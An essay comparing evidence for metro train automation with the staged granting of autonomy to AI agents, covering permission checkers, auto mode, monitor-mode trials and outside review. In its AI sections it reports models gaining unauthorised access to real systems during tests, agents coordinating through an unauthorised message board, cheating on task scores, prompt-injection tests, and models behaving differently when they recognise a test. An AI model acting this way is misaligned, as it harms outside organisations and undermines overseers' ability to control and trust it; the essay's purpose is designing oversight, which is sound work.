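Trains are easier to automate on a closed-off track. A train in a tunnel with platform doors has little need to recognise a lorry or a pedestrian, so its good record may not carry over to a busy open line. The same applies to Rio Tinto's trains, which run through the sparsely populated Pilbara.

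Britain, France and China publish general requirements in advance, while the regulators in California, Washington and Delhi attached conditions to particular steps. With advance rules, an operator knows what it must prove, and it is harder to lower the standard once new trains are waiting to enter service. But such rules can leave out a local hazard, such as BART's wet tunnels, or measure reliability more than safety, as China's limits on delays do.

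Britain's comparison with human performance can draw on a partial record of how human drivers perform. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites an estimate that drivers of passenger trains pass a stop signal without permission about once in 43,000 opportunities. By the 3/n rule, a machine could show that it does at least as well by completing about 129,000 such opportunities without an error. The work drivers do beyond their listed tasks is much harder to count.

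Regulators also differ in whether they can block a step toward autonomy or only comment on it. Washington's commission could refuse to extend automatic driving, whereas Japan's ministry left the decision to restart in Yokohama to the operator. Hong Kong's drills show why the power to refuse should cover tests as well as passenger service.

### Are unattended lines safer?

France publishes unusually detailed figures. In 2024, 14 of its 31 metro lines ran unattended (GoA4) and carried 43% of metro trips. In the French safety authority's *Rapport annuel 2024*, Fasquel (2025) warns that the lines differ too much for a safety ranking of networks to be meaningful. The figures still help show what can distort a comparison.

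The four fatal accidents Fasquel describes all happened on Paris Lines 2, 7 and 11, which have drivers and no platform doors. If deaths were equally likely on any metro trip, the chance of all four happening on driven lines would be about 11%. One year's deaths are therefore weak evidence of a difference between driven and driverless lines, and they cannot separate the effect of the driver from that of the doors.

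Deliberate intrusions onto the track are more common, with 4,280 on lines without platform doors and 79 on lines with them. Per trip, they were roughly 20 to 30 times as common on lines without doors. Part of this gap may come from how intrusions are counted, because unattended lines without doors, such as Lyon's, can automatically detect people on the track, while no French system automatically detects someone climbing over a platform door.

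Comparing the same stations before and after platform doors were installed isolates the effect of the doors better. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of such studies, reports that suicides fell by about 60% in Hong Kong, 76% in Tokyo and 89% in Seoul. *Suicide patterns on the London Underground railway system, 2000–2010* found fewer suicide attempts on the Jubilee line, which has drivers but also platform doors at some stations. Much of the apparent safety of unattended lines could therefore come from their platform doors.

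Platform doors also create a hazard. The OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) records the death of a passenger trapped by a platform door on the unattended Line 15. The title attributes the death to a failure of the automatic system, but the summary does not establish whether the cause was a malfunction or an operating error.

The type of train also matters for falls inside trains. Among French metros with rubber tyres, passengers fall less often on unattended lines than on driven ones. But many of the unattended lines use VAL, a system of small automatic trains first used in Lille, and falls are much rarer on VAL trains than on other unattended trains. New equipment can temporarily increase falls, because trains brake sharply more often while engineers are still correcting faults.

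Even the choice of denominator can bias the comparison. French unattended lines ran 53% of the train-kilometres but carried only 43% of the trips, partly because many of their trains are small, so they ran about 50% more train-kilometres per trip than driven lines. If both had the same number of accidents per trip, the unattended lines would have a third fewer accidents per train-kilometre.

The French figures don't show whether the two kinds of line differ in their rate of the worst accidents, because neither has had a collision, derailment or similar accident that caused serious injuries since national monitoring began in 2006. By the 3/n rule, 19 years without one show only that these accidents happen less than about once every six years across the whole system.

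### Are they more reliable?

Imperial College London runs benchmarking groups through which metros share data. Its study of 23 lines, *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, found that unattended running could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The "limited available data" on reliability favoured automated lines. A later summary in Community of Metros' *Optimisation of Train Availability* also describes unattended lines as generally more reliable, but notes that incidents can be harder to manage.

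In France in 2024, staff-led evacuations between stations were more common per kilometre on lines with drivers than on lines without them. But in Toulouse that year, a passenger pulled an evacuation handle after an unattended train missed a station, and more than 1,000 people had to leave eight trains between stations.

The age of the lines complicates the comparison. According to UITP's *Automated metros*, the number of GoA4 lines worldwide grew from 62 to 80 between 2017 and 2020, so more than a fifth of them had been running for about three years or less. New trains and track may be more reliable with or without a driver, but new systems also have early faults. Rennes opened its unattended line b in 2022 and had to close it for more than five months in 2024 after an incident involving the guidance system, and a count of delays per kilometre would not include that closure.

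Platform doors affect delays too. *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, by Barron, Canavan and colleagues, covers 33 metros and finds that doors add 4 to 15 seconds to each stop, mostly because the railway must check that nobody is trapped between the platform doors and the train doors. It still finds a net benefit, largely because safer platforms cause fewer delays. A line could gain much of this benefit by installing doors and keeping its drivers.

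Crowding also affects delays. *Quantifying the Causal Operational Determinants of Service Reliability in Urban Rail Transit* (Yao, Zhang and Graham, 2026) covers 46 metros and counts incidents that caused delays of at least five minutes. It estimates that using 1% more of the available capacity raises the incident rate by 0.49%. It does not compare grades of automation, but the result suggests that an unattended line could have fewer delays simply because its trains are less crowded.

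A fairer test would follow the same line before and after conversion and compare it with a line that received new trains and doors but kept its drivers. Under its plan, Washington could provide part of this evidence if it installs the new signalling and doors some time before removing its operators.

### Why some unattended lines carry staff

Imperial's researchers found that some metros put attendants on every train of a line that can run without them, for reasons such as customer service. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* calls this "Attended GoA4". The official grades have no category for such a line, because they are defined as if anyone working aboard is needed to run the train.

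If a train runs even when its attendant fails to turn up, the attendant is probably there for service or reassurance. By this test, the attendants on the Docklands Light Railway and the drivers on China's new lines are there mainly for safety.

Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* argues that staff aboard do not improve the system's own safety or availability, but could make passengers significantly safer. In a serious accident, passengers on an unattended train may have to evacuate themselves, with only the control centre to guide them.

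The British drivers' union ASLEF makes a similar argument about emergencies. It also told the Office of Rail and Road that passengers with limited mobility could have no help boarding if trains lack both level access and staff. Operators tend to see automation as a way to help passengers more. UITP (2021), which represents the industry, argues that staff who no longer sit in a cab can spend their time with passengers. It reports that in cities with both automated and conventional lines, passengers are more satisfied with the automated ones, even after years of service.

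That argument assumes what UITP calls "equal staffing levels". An operator that uses automation to halve its staff cannot also promise that passengers will see more staff. The union's concern is therefore strongest where the business case depends on wage savings.

There is less evidence that labour agreements keep staff on trains that could run without them. RATP's agreement on Line 1 settled where the drivers would go, and the trains still became unattended. Unions also keep some bargaining power when attendants replace drivers. Slashdot's *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains* (2024), a repost of a news story, reports that Transport for London's study found little benefit for the cost. It adds that driverless Tube trains would still carry staff who could strike, as they do on the Docklands Light Railway.

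Passengers' trust may be a better reason to keep someone aboard. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people in 23 European countries which grade they would find most acceptable, in a survey reported in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*.

| Grade | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| GoA1, manual | 10% |
| GoA2, semi-automatic | 36% |
| GoA3, driverless with an attendant | 47% |
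| GoA4, unattended | 7% |

The drop from GoA3 to GoA4 suggests that people mind losing the last member of staff much more than losing the driver. But the survey doesn't support Dressler and colleagues' conclusion that only 7% accepted unattended trains, because respondents could choose only one grade, and someone who preferred GoA3 might still have been willing to ride at GoA4. In a separate question, 53% had no preference between human and autonomous operation.

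The sample was also uneven. Almost half the respondents lived in southern Europe, 61% were men, and 44% had used trains less than once a month or not at all in the past year. Some volunteered through social media, and the rest came from a commercial panel.

Earlier studies that Dressler and colleagues reviewed help to explain the preference for staff. People feared being alone during an assault or a medical emergency and doubted that remote staff could help. In one study, 60% wanted a visible driver's cab even on a fully automatic train. Evidence of how quickly help reaches a passenger might ease these fears, but a good collision record would not.

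Using autonomous transport may change people's minds about it. In one of the earlier studies, 88% of people who had used it supported its use in public transport, though enthusiasts may also be more likely to try it. Dressler and colleagues suggest surveying people who have travelled at GoA4. If regular passengers still wanted an attendant after several years, the railway would have a reason to keep one even if the train could run without one.

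## Granting autonomy to AI agents by degrees: which rail lessons hold

Some metros keep attendants on trains that can run without them. AI agents, too, can often do more than they are allowed to. Their developers and users limit them through permissions, the settings that determine which actions an agent may take without asking.

### How agents gain autonomy in 2026

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read and change files, run commands and use other software. Under manual approval, it proposes a command and waits for the user to approve it. Users can also approve a class of commands in advance, or bypass the checks and let the agent work alone for hours. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning.

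In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI model reviews potentially risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with approval checks bypassed. Anthropic made the decision itself, using tests it ran or commissioned. Users can switch back, and a business customer's administrators can turn auto mode off for their whole organisation.

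The most informative test involved 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the checker blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, but the result is still good evidence that people approve requests out of habit.

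Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the comparison left out unflagged sessions. If the system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

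Users tend to give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default they never liked. Personal experience is also limited evidence of safety, since even 750 sessions without a serious accident would show only that such accidents happen in fewer than about one session in 250.

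Researchers have proposed scales of agent autonomy that resemble the grades of train automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
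| L4 | Approver | Asks only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can watch and switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to help decide how strictly an organisation should govern each agent. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

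### What 10,000 harmless actions show

Suppose a company lets an agent take 10,000 actions and finds none harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 3 in every 10,000 actions could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. If the company then lets the agent take a million actions a day, up to 300 of them could be harmful.

Agents gather experience much faster than trains. At a million actions a day, three days without harm would lower the upper limit on the estimated rate of harm to one harmful action a day.

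But the rule assumes the trials are independent, and actions in the same session usually are not, because they follow from the same request. Suppose the 10,000 actions came from 100 sessions of 100 actions each, and that harm depends mostly on whether the agent misunderstood the request. The company then has only 100 trials, so up to 3% of sessions could go wrong. At a million actions a day, or 10,000 sessions, up to 300 sessions could go wrong daily, each with several harmful actions.

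A test that Anthropic commissioned has a similar limitation. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried to mislead agents by planting instructions in material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate of similar attacks would be below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario were almost identical, the test would be closer to 72 trials, and that upper limit would be about 4%.

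As on a railway, the limit also holds only if every failure is noticed and conditions stay the same. If the company's reviewers recognise only half the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 600 a day. A record from editing web pages would not cover the same agent's use of the payment system, and a new model would need its own record.

### Granting one task at a time

China's lines that are capable of unattended running still have drivers watching the track, and a single automation grade does not show this. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) avoids this problem by rating what an agent can do separately from what an organisation allows it to do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further, setting a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action at each stage of building and running software.

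An agent that helps run an online shop, for example, might rewrite product descriptions by itself, change prices within a set range, and ask before paying any refund. Thousands of good product descriptions would not be a reason to let it pay refunds without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the later announcement explain how Claude Code already divides actions in a similar way.

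| Kind of action | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Allowed |
| Editing files within the project | Allowed, because the user can review the changes later |
| Running most commands, fetching web pages, working outside the project | Checked first |
| Sending secrets or private code to an outside destination | Blocked |

A list of permitted tasks suits trains better than agents, because a train's list is short and an agent can combine permitted actions in ways nobody listed. Reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless, but emailing the records to a stranger is not. Permissions can partly address this by accounting for where information is going. Claude Code's checker treats a chain of commands as one action and checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. If no rule fits a combination, the agent can ask the user,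 but this works only if requests are rare, because users who see too many stop reading them.

### Keeping protection separate from the agent

London Transport's engineers could tolerate errors in automatic driving because a separate system enforced the speed limit. A company can protect its database from an agent in the same way, by giving the agent an account that cannot delete records. Telling the agent not to delete anything is much weaker, because the agent then has to interpret and follow the instruction.

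Claude Code's checker is partly separate from the agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action. The checker's rules also block the agent from changing its own permissions.

Unlike train protection, though, the checker relies on judgement. In an early test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The checker also runs on one of Anthropic's models, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

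This is a reason to use simpler protection against the worst outcomes and leave the rest to the checker. If an agent's account has no permission to delete records, the checker doesn't need to judge whether the user wanted them deleted. The simpler protection must still work the way its owners believe it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Whoever sets up such a test should try to reach the internet from inside it before starting the agent.

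### Running in monitor mode first

BART ran its new train-tracking system for about five years while the old one still controlled train separation. A company that wants an agent to decide on refunds could likewise have it record a decision on every request while staff continue to make the decisions that take effect. Reviewing the disagreements would show where the agent is too generous or too strict, and occasionally where it is better than the staff.

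Anthropic similarly ran its checker on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and it would have wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is a useful measure of inconvenience, but the test gives little information about how often the checker would miss dangerous actions, since ordinary work includes few of them. Nuremberg had the same problem when it tested its platform sensors.

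Monitor mode is harder to use for long tasks. If an agent would have taken a different first step from the employee, its later steps would follow from that step, and nobody can compare them with what the employee did. The company could instead let the agent complete the task in a copy of its systems, or have it prepare the work for someone to release. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages, then send the finished changes to engineers for review. This keeps most of the benefit of a long run if the engineers review the changes properly.

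Singapore's collision shows that the end of a trial can be risky. An agent may leave monitor mode with outdated information about the company's systems, or with access it needed only for testing. The company should check for both before the agent's decisions take effect.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw autonomy

Washington's metro operator, WMATA, ran its trains manually for 15 years after a fault that manual driving did not fix. A condition set beforehand might have required WMATA to restore automatic driving once it had corrected the fault, or explain why it had not. For a pricing agent, a similar condition might remove its permission to change prices after any error above a set amount, and restore that permission once staff have found the cause and tested a correction.

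Claude Code has a simple rule of this kind. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it stops. Unrelated false alarms are unlikely to block three actions in a row, but they can add up to 20 in a very long run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 harmless actions. For such runs, a limit on the proportion of blocked actions would work better.

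Companies may be unable to predict which warning signs will matter, especially with a new technology. A count of blocked actions, for instance, does not include dangerous actions that the checker allowed. Conditions set in advance for withdrawing autonomy should therefore be a minimum, and the company should remain free to withdraw it for other reasons. The main value of setting conditions in advance is that nobody has to argue for a withdrawal once customers depend on the agent.

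The conditions also have to be clear enough for two people to reach the same answer. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

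Even estimates of how long a task an agent can complete depend on the scoring. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate for one OpenAI model was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. A rule that used this measure to set the length of unsupervised runs would have to specify how to score cheating.

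### Practising the fallback

After the collision in Kuala Lumpur, the operator introduced weekly emergency exercises. A company whose agent releases new software could similarly have its staff release a version by hand every month. It could also stop the agent halfway through a task and see whether staff can work out what the agent has done and finish or undo the task. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after someone uses an agent's emergency off switch, so companies cannot assume that switching the agent off is enough.

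Existing practice is weak here. Claude Code returns to manual approval when its checker keeps blocking actions, but in Anthropic's experiment the checker performed far better than human testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the checker missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a person who clicks through the same requests therefore provides little extra protection.

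People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste more than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A useful fallback might therefore be for the agent to stop, describe the remaining work, and wait for someone to approve a new plan.

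A manual fallback need not handle the normal load, though companies may object that they adopted the agent to avoid this work and that no team could take over a million actions a day. The Victoria line's manual mode was slow, but it was enough to clear the line. An online shop could likewise take orders and postpone its price changes. Regular practice would show how much work the staff can handle, and the company could then avoid relying on the agent for more urgent work than that.

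### Letting an outsider refuse

Washington's safety commission refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving to a second line until it had explained its station overruns. An equivalent for agents would be an outside body that could refuse to let an agent change a hospital's records without human approval until the supplier had explained the agent's errors in trials. Customers can already decline to use auto mode, but they have to rely largely on the developer's account of the evidence.

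METR comes closest to being an outside inspector of AI developers, but its access has depended on their consent. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can still withhold confidential material. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence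 METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The paper is right about authority, since METR can embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release. METR's work is still useful, because a regulator with the power to refuse a release would need the same kind of technical examination to use that power well.

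A regulator could set conditions for routine model updates and reserve its veto for large steps, such as giving agents unsupervised control of essential services. If every update needed approval, developers could object that the process would take too long, because they replace models every few months. BART's hearings on closer train spacing lasted 51 days. Washington's second approval came five weeks after WMATA had hoped to start, which would be a tolerable delay for a large step.

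### Where the comparison with trains breaks down

Unlike metro trains, agents are useful largely because they work in open places, such as the web, where strangers may try to mislead them. Rio Tinto's railway is a closer comparison, but few people go near it. A company can create something like a closed track by limiting an agent to a few approved systems, though the agent can then do less.

In an open environment, a test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the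 cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. The rate therefore does not apply to ordinary use, but the incident shows why testers should begin with a closed environment.

Railways also keep the same trains for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models much more often. When Yokohama replaced its older trains, their clean record was no evidence about the new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case that its current models are safe on experience with earlier ones, though it acknowledges that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about common problems with that model, but much weaker evidence about rare ones or about the next model.

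Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and training. A railway could make a similar argument for a slow train with weak brakes, but it would need a new argument before raising the speed limit.

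A design fault may affect every train in a fleet, as Yokohama's did, but a fault in an AI model may affect copies working in thousands of companies at once. Agents can also influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) studied an OpenAI evaluation in which agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another. Multiplying their individual failure rates, as engineers do for two independent signalling units, would have greatly underestimated the risk. However, the developer of a shared model can correct a fault in every copy at once.

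Stopping is also less reliable as a safeguard for agents than for trains. A stationary train is usually safe, but an agent that stops while moving records between databases may leave some in both and others in neither. Stopping an agent after it has published a secret doesn't make the information private again. Companies can create safe stopping points by making a backup first and having the agent work in small steps that staff can undo. An action that nobody can undo, such as a large payment, has to be checked beforehand.

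Finally, a track circuit behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's risk report lists this among the limits of its evidence. A good test result may show only how the agent behaves when it recognises a test. Running an agent in monitor mode on real work reduces this problem, because the work looks the same as it will after the trial, but the agent may still be able to tell that its decisions have no effect.
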